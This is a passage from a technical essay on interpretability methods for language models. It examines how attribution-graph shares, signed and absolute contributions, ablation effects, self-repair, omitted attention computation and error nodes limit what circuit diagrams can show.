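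Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent edges and mixing in positive ones may act as a kind of regularisation that brings the circuit closer to the whole model. Their results on private test data are also mixed. With both remedies and the more thorough search, CMD improved slightly for GPT-2 small on IOI, from 0.03 to 0.02, but worsened for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, from 0.14 to 0.45.

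Some researchers leave such edges out. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, chose its circuits by absolute score using five random seeds. For its diagram of how groups of components interact, it kept the edges that appeared with at least four seeds and dropped any that showed both signs. This simplifies the diagram and loses little if the sign changes are noise. But a component's contribution can also change sign because the same behaviour hurts on some prompts and helps on others. Head 10.7, for example, makes the correct name less likely on IOI prompts and makes the wrong word less likely in "All's fair in love and".

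Signs also matter when researchers combine methods. For the *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of several methods. One of these learns an unsigned importance between 0 and 1 for each edge, so they first had to recover the signs from another method's scores or from a gradient. The average had the highest CPR in the competition in all three settings they entered. They also tried the unsigned shares of Ferrando and Voita but dropped them because the results were clearly weaker. The missing signs may not be the only reason, since those shares also don't depend on which answer the analyst wants to explain.

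### The repeated name

A test by Chen and colleagues shows more directly what an unsigned method can miss. On IOI prompts, the model tends to copy earlier names, which favours "John", while the circuit uses the second "John" to suppress that name. The credit for the second mention combines both effects, so it can be positive even when suppression is strong.

To separate them, Chen and colleagues used control prompts with three different names. The third name stands where the repeated one would be, and nothing suppresses it. Let $c$ be the credit this name receives for predicting itself, which includes copying, and $b$ the credit it receives for predicting one of the other names, which reflects only its position. Let $s$ be the credit that the second "John" receives for predicting John. The values in their results correspond to the score

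$$E = \frac{c - s}{c - b}$$

A score of 0 means that copying survived in full, and 1 means that suppression erased it.

| Method | Copying, $c$ | Position alone, $b$ | Repeated name, $s$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 54.5% | −4.3% | 2.1% | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% | 0.67 |
| UNPACK | 23.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 1.09 |
| Ferrando and Voita | 7.2% | 7.2% | 4.8% | undefined |

All three signed methods show that suppression removed most of the copying. The scores from Ferrando and Voita's method do not depend on the target, so $c$ and $b$ are equal. The method therefore shows no copying signal, and the score becomes 2.4/0, which is undefined.

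Chen and colleagues still count the fall from 7.2% to 4.8% as some sign of suppression. But the second "John" would get the same 4.8% if the target were Mary. The fall shows that the position contributed less on IOI prompts than on the controls, and it could have been just as large if the circuit had been promoting John.

The differences between the signed methods are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that a higher $E$ does not mean a better method. The score is a ratio whose denominator is a difference, so its stability depends on how much copying a method detects. For UNPACK that difference is 15.2 points, and a one-point change in $s$ moves $E$ by 0.07. For AttnLRP it is 58.8 points, and the same change moves $E$ by 0.02.

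The sign of a contribution is informative in other models. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with UNPACK on five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all five, the second mention of the name received less credit than the first. In three, its credit was negative, so repeating the name counted against predicting it. A method that allows only non-negative shares could not have shown this.

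## Whether a large share means a large effect

A large share need not mean a large effect, because the share describes the original run. Removing a component produces a different run, in which other parts of the network may behave differently. If x1 supplies +362.5% of y, the share implies that removing x1 should lower y by 362.5% of its value, or 14.5, but the actual change may differ. Chen and colleagues say that a large contribution in their own scores need not mean that a component is causally necessary, and they give the example of the layer-0 heads, which receive high credit on every prompt.

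The next table compares predictions and effects in the example graph. Removing a node means setting its activation to zero and recomputing everything after it.

| Removed | Total path contribution to y | Predicted change in y | Actual change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| g | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| x2 | −10.5 | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| x1 | +14.5 | −14.5 | −4.5 |
| x1 and x2 together | +4 | −4 | −4 |

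Only the prediction for x1 fails. Without x1, f's pre-activation is −4, so f switches off and y loses the 5 units f supplied. g also falls from 4 to 3, which raises y by 0.5. So although x1 has the largest contribution, removing x2 changes y more than twice as much as removing x1 does.

As with the earlier estimate for the edge x1→f, the predicted slope is correct for only the first third of the distance, after which f is zero.

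The effects are also not additive. Removing x1 lowers y by 4.5 and removing x2 raises it by 10.5. These changes sum to a rise of 6, but removing both lowers y by 4.

A threshold can also make the effect of removing an input larger than the input's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues use features with an activation function called JumpReLU, which passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose f had a threshold of 1.5, and a minor input supplied 0.6 of its value of 2. Removing that input would lower f's pre-activation to 1.4, so f would drop to zero and y would fall by 5 units instead of 1.5.

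### The replacement value

The size of a component's effect depends on the value that replaces its output. Setting g to zero raises y by 2. Setting it to 3, its value on the contrasting prompt with x1 = 0, raises y by only 0.5. Because f is zero on that prompt, its effect is −5 either way. The effect of f is therefore 2.5 times as large as that of g when both are replaced with zero, and ten times as large when both are replaced with their values from the contrasting prompt.

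*FlyHack* (2026) measured how much the choice of reference point matters in a visual model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. It removed every connection in turn and compared the effects with scores from edge attribution patching. The rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.872 when both were based on replacing a connection's activity with its average, but 0.126 when the scores were based on replacing it with zero and the experiment still used the average. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that patching a circuit and ablating it had different effects in all five cases tested. A share calculated with one reference point is therefore a poor guide to the result of an experiment that uses another.

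### Redundancy

A component can also seem unimportant because another one does the same job. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) ablated features one at a time, and notes that a feature with a "sibling" may appear to have no effect on a later feature because the sibling still activates that later feature.

Contributions still add up when they are redundant. If two siblings each add 3 to a node's value, removing either one lowers that value by 3. The effect disappears when the experimenter records a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a feature is active or whether a given token ranks first, or when a downstream value has already reached a ceiling.

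*DifFRACT* describes a related case in an image generator, where changing a feature had a visible effect only when other features were changed too. The feature responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges, and the graph suggested that it suppresses cat features on dog prompts. Inverting it alone did not turn the dog into a cat in any of 36 images. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 images but produced only one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of images. The joint test used different strengths from the single tests, so it does not isolate the suppressor's contribution. Still, someone who tested only the suppressor would have concluded that its negative edges had no effect.

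### Self-repair

Later components can also compensate for a loss, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this on ordinary text. They removed one attention head at a time by substituting its output from unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution $c$ to that logit:

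$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta c$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many later-layer heads showed self-repair in models of several sizes and families. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct logit. For some heads with sizeable contributions, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between contribution and effect. An analyst therefore cannot correct for self-repair by scaling every share down by a fixed percentage.

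Possibly 30% of the repair comes from normalisation alone. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes, the effect on the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c$$

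Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the factor by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ = 1.02. The rescaling raises the existing logit by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, while removing the head's contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, less than half the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output.

The rest involves components that do respond. Some MLP neurons partly erase what earlier components wrote, and they erase less when those components write less. Copy suppression also weakens when earlier layers predict a token less strongly, and it explains some of the backup behaviour in the IOI circuit.

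Some of this counts as repair only because the comparison uses direct contributions. Suppose g in the example were computed from f instead of the inputs, as g = 2·f, which would still give g a value of 4. f would then contribute +5 to y directly and −2 through g, so removing f would lower y by 3. The formula above gives a self-repair of 2, but the contributions along the two paths add up to 3, exactly the amount y falls. An attribution graph can account for erasure in the same way, as long as the features involved stay active. It cannot account for changes in normalisation or attention, because it holds both fixed.

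### Does influence predict ablation effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their influence scores by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. For each ablation, they measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after, which is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two differ more. A feature's influence on the logits predicted this divergence best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and then its activation. Including paths through intermediate nodes therefore adds information that direct edges lack.

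The test provides less evidence about the size of a share. The correlation compares the logarithm of influence with the logarithm of the divergence, so it would be perfect if the divergence grew in proportion to influence, to its square or to its cube. Some curvature is expected, since doubling a small change in the logits roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The divergence also has no sign, so it can be equally large whether removing a feature makes the answer more or less likely.

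In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated the earlier feature in each pair and compared its influence on the later feature with the resulting change in the later feature's activation. They divided this change by the original activation and dropped its sign, because influence is unsigned. Averaged over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation was 0.72, and few pairs combined a large influence with no effect or the reverse.

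A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. Influences of 50%, 30% and 20% have a correlation of 1 with effects in the ratio 50:30:20, and also with effects in the ratio 98:1.5:0.5. A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that pairs with more influence tend to have larger effects, but it does not show that a feature with 30% of the influence has three times the effect of one with 10%.

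Across the four nodes of the example graph, the rank correlation between influence on y and the size of the effect is even higher, at 0.8.

| Node | Influence on y | Change in y when removed |
|---|---|---|
| f | 62.5% | −5 |
| x2 | 56.25% | +10.5 |
| x1 | 43.75% | −4.5 |
| g | 25% | +2 |

Ranking by influence gives the right order of effects, except that f and x2 are swapped. These two have similar influence, but one has twice the effect of the other, in the opposite direction. In Parekh's patching test, consensus nodes shifted the answer about twelve times as far as other nodes with similar influence, which suggests that such gaps are also common in real models.

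Applying the feature-to-feature test to the example shows that the errors come from cancellation. At g, where nothing cancels, removing x1 lowers the value by 25% and removing x2 lowers it by 75%, exactly their shares. At f, where x1 and x2 partly cancel, removing x1 lowers the value by 100%, although its share is only 60%. Removing x2, which has a share of 40%, triples the value. Once the sign is dropped, this rise would count as an effect of 200%, with no indication that x2 had been holding f down.

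If a prediction has a sign, that sign can be tested. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared first-order predictions with the effects of ablating single features, and found that predictions from gradients had the right sign far more often than predictions from probes. This result is encouraging for signed contributions, but influence scores don't predict the direction of an effect.

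### Edges that almost have to pass

Some of the pairs behind the 0.72 were also easy to get right. When Ameisen and colleagues ablate a feature, they compute the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed over a range of layers, here from the layer where the feature reads its input to two layers later. They also freeze the attention patterns. Within that range, the ablation can affect a later feature only through the ablated feature's direct contribution. The edge in the graph was calculated from the same decoder and encoder vectors and the same frozen attention.

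Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in such experiments. If feature A excites B and B excites C in the graph, inhibiting A will weaken B almost by construction, so the real test is whether C weakens too. A stricter correlation would leave out the pairs that a direct edge explains.

Their case studies also suggest that single features have smaller effects than one would expect from reading the graph literally. To change the output noticeably, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. When the model completed an acronym, reversing a single feature that promotes the letter A barely affected the answer. The effect became clear when they set the feature to −5 times its original value, a change six times as large as removing it. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only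 partly. They also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect for each feature or group of features, so the published effects are close to the maximum for this kind of intervention.

### Knockouts in the Pythia models

Chen and colleagues report higher correlations from a test on five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component acts on all later attention heads, and separately on all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to one of these two groups and measured the rise in perplexity on 200 new passages of text.

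| Model | Attention, within-layer correlation | MLPs, within-layer correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Each figure averages rank correlations calculated separately within each layer. This makes the test harder in one respect, because knowing that early components matter more doesn't help to rank components in the same layer. But Chen and colleagues used only five components from each layer and chose them to spread across the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than five chosen at random.

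The scores are also raw amounts, not shares. For an MLP, the score is the length of the vector that a component adds to the neurons' pre-activations. For an attention head, it is the spread of the component's contributions to the attention scores across positions, because adding the same amount at every position would not change the attention pattern. Chen and colleagues add these amounts over all later heads or MLPs without dividing by any total. Normalising at each receiver first would divide the amounts by different totals, which could change how the components rank. The experiment therefore supports the unnormalised strengths but does not show how well shares would do.

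### Pairs of features in an image generator

*DifFRACT* tested normalised influence in a setup close to that of Ameisen and colleagues. For each of 86 graphs, it took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. It ablated each one in the original image generator and recorded the change in the pre-activations of the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph.

The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs explaining a feature in the image stream and 0.55 for those explaining a feature in the text stream. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The medians for two other image generators were 0.64 and 0.57. These results are reasonably close to the 0.72 for language models, especially since the test covered only the 30 most influential features, which left out many easy comparisons between strong and weak ones.

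Pairs with similar influence could differ tenfold or more in their effects, which is the more important result for anyone who wants to read influence as a percentage. Part of this spread may arise because influence is a fraction of what reaches the later feature, while the recorded effect is a raw change in that feature's pre-activation. A source that supplies 20% of a feature with a value of 50 should have ten times the raw effect of one that supplies 20% of a feature with a value of 5. Dividing each effect by the feature's original value, as Ameisen and colleagues did, would remove this source of disagreement, though cancellation and thresholds would remain.

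On 30 targets, allowing the algorithm to trace three times as many nodes made the graph more complete but raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

### What happens to the logit

Oskin compared contributions and effects in the same units. The direct contributions of a group of components add up to the amount by which the predicted token's logit should fall when the group is removed. On the main model, removing the top 4, 16 and 64 components lowered the logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of that amount.

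Oskin attributes the shortfall in actual effects, relative to predicted ones, to self-repair by the remaining components. Some of it probably comes from layer normalisation, since zeroing components shrinks the residual stream and so inflates every logit. On GPT-2 small, the ratio of actual to predicted effect was negative. Oskin calls this impossible, but Rushing and Nanda's results suggest it can happen, because zeroing a helpful head can raise the logit through layer normalisation alone.

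Oskin addresses this by measuring damage with the margin, the logit difference between the predicted token and its strongest competitor. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the margin unchanged. Rescaling the logits does change the margin, but by less than it changes the predicted token's logit. The 2% increase in the earlier example adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.08 to a margin of 4.

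Oskin also checked signed shares directly by deleting single components and measuring the loss to the prediction. Shares and losses had a correlation of 0.60.

| Component's share | Average cost of deleting it, in logits |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | about 0.33 |
| 5% to 15% | about 0.8 |
| Over 15% | more than 2 |

This is some of the best evidence that a larger share of the net total goes with a larger effect. Averages over such wide groups cannot show that the effect is proportional to the share. The correlation is 0.60, so shares account for only about a third of the variation in effect.

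The shares include only what a component writes directly to the output, so they are also biased towards late layers. The later half of the main model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the top 16 from the earlier half.

### Carrying, needing and sufficing

By one count, the prediction depends on 53 components, which together reach 90% of the net total. Oskin's interventions gave two other counts.

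| Question | Median number of components |
|---|---|
| How many add up to 90% of the net total? | 53 |
| How many must be removed, from the largest contribution down, to change the predicted token? | 13 |
| How many are enough to produce the token with everything else at that position set to zero? | 8 |

The 13 components are needed as a group, and removing any one of them may change nothing. Removing the same number of random components rarely changed the token. For some predictions, no group of top contributors changed the token when removed, and the median excludes those predictions.

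To find a sufficient set, Oskin's search starts with the components whose removal changes the token. It keeps these, zeroes the other components at that position, and reruns the model. If the model does not predict the original token, some of the kept components have probably lost their inputs, so the search restores the components that supply them. Once the model predicts the token again, the search removes every component it can without changing the token. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model made correctly from the token embedding alone.

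Large shares do not reliably identify the components that can reproduce the token on their own. Keeping only the eight components with the largest contributions reproduced it on just 7% of predictions, and keeping eight random components never did. A component that contributes a lot in the full model can contribute almost nothing once the components that feed into it are removed.

The three edges into y show that these questions can have different answers. If y is Mary's lead over John, the model answers Mary when y is positive. f alone exceeds 90% of the net total, and removing it changes the answer because y falls to −1. f is also sufficient by itself, with y = 5. The direct edge from x2 makes the smallest contribution of the three, but it is sufficient too, with y = 1, because zeroing everything else also removes g, which would otherwise outweigh it. A prediction can therefore depend on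 f in the full network even when a set of edges without f is sufficient to produce it.

Oskin found many such alternatives. The search succeeded on 85% of predictions when it started from random components and on 89% with the usual start, and both starts gave a median of six components on that sample. The average overlap between the two resulting sets was 0.31 (shared components divided by all components in either set), or about three shared components for two sets of six. That is far more than chance would produce, but in a fifth of cases the two sets had no component in common.

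The number eight also depends on the procedure. A simpler search returned a median of 16 components when all the others were set to zero, and 18 when Oskin replaced them with the predictions of a fixed linear map of the residual stream, so zeroing alone does not explain the small sizes. All these sizes are upper bounds, because a better search might find smaller sets. They also apply to a single position, with the rest of the text processed normally, and the search requires the right answer in advance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) is suitably cautious about its own tests on attention heads, using "necessity" and "sufficiency" only as names for the outcomes of specific interventions. Anyone who claims that eight components produce an answer should likewise report where the search began, what replaced the other components, and whether a second search found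 the same eight.

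## What the graph omits before shares are computed

Shares that sum to 100% divide up only what the graph contains. Every attribution graph omits part of the model's computation, and no choice of total can recover it. Some graphs stop partway through the model. The graph in *DifFRACT*, for example, omits the last 41 of the image generator's 57 blocks. A feature can therefore have 40% of the influence on a later feature without the graph showing whether either one affects the finished image.

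The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues reach the output but leave out some of the computation that leads to it. For each omission, their paper includes prompts on which the missing part was the most interesting.

### Why the model looked there

Because these graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they cannot show why a head attended where it did. One prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends on the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying it. The likely mechanism is induction, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it. The graph has no edge showing that "Sally" was selected because it came after "Aunt".

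The graph omits more when the model answers a multiple-choice question. Asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option (B), the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that fire on correct answers and showed through interventions that they are crucial. They suspect that these features work by steering attention, but they call much of this account conjecture.

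A share can also be low because the graph omits a word's effect on attention patterns. In the graph for the prompt where the model completes an invented acronym, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing those patterns.

In the example graph, suppose the direct edge from x2 to y passes through an attention head, which gives x2's position a weight of 0.5 and copies a value of 2 from it, contributing +1 to y. Suppose also that this weight depends mostly on x1 and would fall to 0.1 without it. Removing x1 would then lower y by 5.3 instead of 4.5, because x2's direct contribution would drop from 1 to 0.2. No edge in the graph represents this extra effect of 0.8, and the direct edge's whole contribution is still attributed to x2.

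### Attributing the attention pattern

An attention score is the dot product of a query vector, from the position that is looking, and a key vector, from the position it might look at. If each vector is a sum of contributions from features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$q \cdot k = \Big(\sum_a q_a\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_b k_b\Big) = \sum_a \sum_b q_a \cdot k_b$$

For "Sally", an important pair would be "the current word is Aunt" on the query side and "the previous word was Aunt" on the key side. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quadratically. With a hundred active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. The behaviour may also be spread across several heads, and then no single head's scores would explain it.

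These terms are hard to turn into shares because a raw attention score, like a raw logit, has no fixed zero. A pair of features can supply half of the score for "Sally" without affecting the choice of position, if it raises every other position's score by the same amount. Each term also depends on two features, and removing either one removes the whole term, so crediting both in full would count it twice.

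*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes this easier by training a model further so that its attention becomes sparse. In one case study, where the model gives "small" as the opposite of "large", five key–query pairs in late layers account for 80% of the absolute attribution on the edges from the "large" features to the "small" logit.

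The study then traced what had produced those five pairs. Features for bracketed tokens at the final position mainly shaped the queries, while features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. The graph could therefore show that the word "opposite" helped direct attention, which a graph with frozen attention cannot do. The result agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for the same kind of prompt. But the 80% applies to one group of edges in a model modified to simplify its attention. A similar analysis of the ordinary model required more computation and gave a much more complicated circuit.

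*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces each attention layer with a large set of small heads, only a few of which are active on any token. Each head writes along a single direction, so it can serve as a node much as a transcoder feature does. This gives a finer account of what attention moved, but why a small head attends to a particular token still needs a separate explanation, because its query-key circuit can have many dimensions.

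*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses that question by splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. Some of these parts represent categories of meaning and others represent binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items belong together. Binding could matter for the multiple-choice question because one of the explanations Ameisen and colleagues consider is that the model ties the letter B to 1945 and attends to it directly.

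These methods have not yet become standard. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a review of circuit-tracing replications by several laboratories. In it, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen list extensions that nobody had yet reproduced on open models, including one that accounts for attention. Later studies such as *DifFRACT* still freeze attention.

Hu and colleagues' results illustrate how much a graph can omit. Their features describe only how reasoning training changed a model's MLPs. Before any features are added, the original model and the reasoning model differ on the most likely next token 39.2% of the time. Giving the original model the reasoning model's attention and embeddings reduces this to 28.5%, which removes more than a quarter of the differences without any of the changes that the features describe.

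### Features that stayed off

A graph normally shows only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that another one has suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and familiar questions suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they do not appear in the graph. Explaining why the model sometimes invents an answer requires knowing what suppressed them.

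Suppose the example graph includes such a feature, h = ReLU(3·x2 − 5·x1), which feeds y with a weight of −2. On the usual input h is zero, so its share is 0% whether the analyst divides by the net, absolute or positive total. Removing x1, however, would raise h to 3, which would subtract another 6 from y. In total, y would fall by 10.5 instead of 4.5, so more than half of x1's effect comes from keeping h at zero.

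A contrasting prompt can reveal the missing feature. Compared with a prompt where x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the contributions change by +5 for f, −0.5 for g, 0 for the direct edge from x2 and +6 for h. These changes sum to 10.5, and h now has 57% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues similarly compared Michael Jordan with the invented name "Michael Batkin" and examined features active on either prompt. The approach depends on finding a suitable second prompt. They also suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, which would mean searching tens of millions of features.

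One might hope to find suppression in the weights themselves, which are the same on every prompt. The difficulty is that many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together, and most of these have no effect on the model's behaviour. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight $V_{s\to t}$ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together:

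$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s\to t}$$

The more reliably a source suppresses its target, the more completely the filter hides the connection between them. If the source always keeps the target off, $a_s a_t$ is always zero, and the filter removes the connection however strong it is. For example, if h fired only when x1 was absent, the filter would give the weight of −5 from x1 to h a value of zero.

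### When error nodes fill the graph

Every trace that reaches an error node ends there. In most of Ameisen and colleagues' case studies, enough of the graph ran through features to reveal a mechanism. An exception was a prompt, written in scrambled words and erratic capitals, that asked for malware. The model refused, and the graph showed features related to refusal at the start of its reply. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show which parts of the request had triggered the refusal.

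The prompt was very different from the transcoder's training text, so a poor reconstruction is unsurprising. But unusual prompts are often the ones that safety researchers most want to understand. The problem also affects other prompts. In many cases in the same review of replications, there were too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

The treatment of error nodes also changes the shares. If the +1 that y receives directly from x2 came from an error node, f's absolute share would be 62.5% with the error included in the total and 71.4% without it. The second figure is f's share of only the input that the features explain. On the scrambled prompt, shares calculated this way could sum to 100% while covering almost none of the input to the nodes in question.

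Better transcoders reduce the problem gradually. With the same number of active features, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) achieved a replacement score 0.04 higher and a completeness score 0.008 higher than a design that limits active features separately in each layer. Matching the model's output more closely does not necessarily help. The replication review describes fine-tuning a set of transcoders until the KL divergence between the replacement model and GPT-2 fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

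### Steps that a cross-layer feature skips

Cross-layer transcoders can also remove real steps, as they may have done with the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features described earlier. Whether this matters depends on what the steps were doing. In many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so information from earlier layers fades unless the model keeps amplifying it. If a chain of Copenhagen features only amplifies the same information, replacing it with one feature loses little.

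The shares become misleading if the graph omits a feature that takes part in the chain. Suppose f contributes only +2 to y directly, and the other +3 arrives through a later feature d that f switches on. A cross-layer transcoder could learn to reproduce d's output as part of f. The graph would then show +5 on f→y and give d no share, although removing d from the real model would lower y by 3. The graph would still correctly credit f as the origin, but a reader would not know that intervening on d could change the answer.

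### Does the replacement respond like the model?

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the local replacement model responds to a change as the original 18-layer model does. They made the same change at one token position in both models, either altering an earlier feature or adding a feature's encoder vector or a random direction, and compared how the activations in each later layer changed. They froze attention in both models, so the comparison excludes any difference that changes in attention would have caused.

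One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling one of the vectors cannot bring the error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this distance comes from direction rather than size.

The errors compound in later layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model freezes the normalisation divisors, which in the real model would adjust to the change. Larger sets of features reconstructed activations better and were easier to interpret, but they were less accurate on the size of the response and showed signs of being slightly less accurate on its direction.

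Errors in size are the more serious problem for shares. An analyst who expects a feature with a 30% share to have a matching effect several layers later needs the response to have the right size as well as the right direction.

Giving each layer its own transcoder does not clearly solve this. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a lower error one layer after the change, but the errors then built up slightly faster in the largest ones. These results do not show that skipping steps makes a replacement respond less accurately overall.

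Hu and colleagues target the problem more directly during training. They pass the replacement's activations at each layer through the rest of the original model, and the original's activations through the rest of the replacement, and penalise any resulting change in the output. After this training, replacing only some of the layers always disturbed the output less than replacing all of them, which suggests that later layers were not compensating for errors in earlier ones. However, the test used ordinary activations, so it does not show how the trained replacement responds to a perturbation.

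### One edge or two

Even a complete and accurate graph has to divide the network into units. Splitting f into two features changed the absolute shares earlier, and splitting a single edge can do the same. Because an edge adds up every linear route between two nodes, the edge of +1 from x2 to y could consist of +5 through the residual stream and −4 through a head. Drawing the routes separately leaves y and every other contribution unchanged, but the shares become:

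| Source | Signed share | Absolute share, one edge | Absolute share, two edges | Positive share, one edge | Positive share, two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 125% | 62.5% | 31.25% | 83.3% | 50% |
| g | −50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| x2, direct | 25% | 12.5% | 56.25% | 16.7% | 50% |

The signed shares stay the same because +5 and −4 still sum to +1. The absolute total doubles from 8 to 16, which halves the absolute shares of f and g. This change carries through to the inputs, so the influence of x1 falls from 43.75% to 21.9%, although nothing about x1 has changed.

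Splitting the edge into 1 + d and −d would raise the absolute total to 8 + 2d, so f's share would be 5/(8 + 2d). Increasing d could make this share arbitrarily small. An absolute share therefore depends on the chosen division as well as on the network.

The finer division may still be worth making if an experimenter can switch off the head on its own. Doing so will raise y from 4 to 8, which cannot be predicted from the single edge of +1. But if the two routes always change together, separating them only makes every other source look less important.

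Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within an error node. The node's contribution to a target is a single number, so +1 could be the sum of +5 and −4 from features that the transcoder failed to learn. Error nodes can therefore have a small share even when the missing computation is large.

In practice, how the transcoder is trained determines most of the units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. They also found that larger transcoders had more specific features. The share assigned to a feature that promotes "during" therefore depends partly on how many features the transcoder has. Grouping similar features by hand can correct for this on one prompt, but a different subset may be active on the next.

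Features may also be the wrong kind of unit for some computations. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a form of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup features for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The replication review describes this as transcoders "shattering" the geometry. Shares assigned to the lookup features could be correct for one sum without revealing the general rule the model uses for addition.

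### Extracting the circuit again

Earlier sections showed that the choice of pruning threshold can affect which edges survive and that some edge scores change sign between samples. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) examined several other choices. They trained eight-layer transformers to write the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof rules were fixed and known, so differences between circuits could not come from a change in the task.

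Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set, usually for the ten highest-ranked items. The comparisons below use prompts that both models solved, except for the last row, which also includes near misses. "Connections" here means groups of connections of the same kind in the same layer.

| What they compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Heads in a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero | 0.67 |
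| The same heads, with ties broken at random | 0.03 |
| Connections in the same two models | 0.16 |
| Connections in models trained from different random seeds | 0.36 to 0.55 |
| Connections in two extractions from the same model | 0.78 to 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same graphs and scores. Many of the 1,024 heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order. It therefore tended to pick the same head numbers in both models, which produced most of the overlap.

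The drop to 0.03 does not show that the models work differently, either. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so head numbers are arbitrary and two separately trained models could use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads. Grouping connections by layer and type avoids this problem, but the overlap was then 0.16, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline that took the scores into account.

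The high overlap between repeated extractions also needs a chance baseline. In the dense model, random selection from the candidates gave an overlap of about 0.6, so the extractions agreed clearly more than chance would predict. In the sparse model, random selection gave 0.75 to 0.77, so chance could account for nearly all of the overlap. The order of the connections was more informative, since it agreed across extractions far better than random orderings did in both models.

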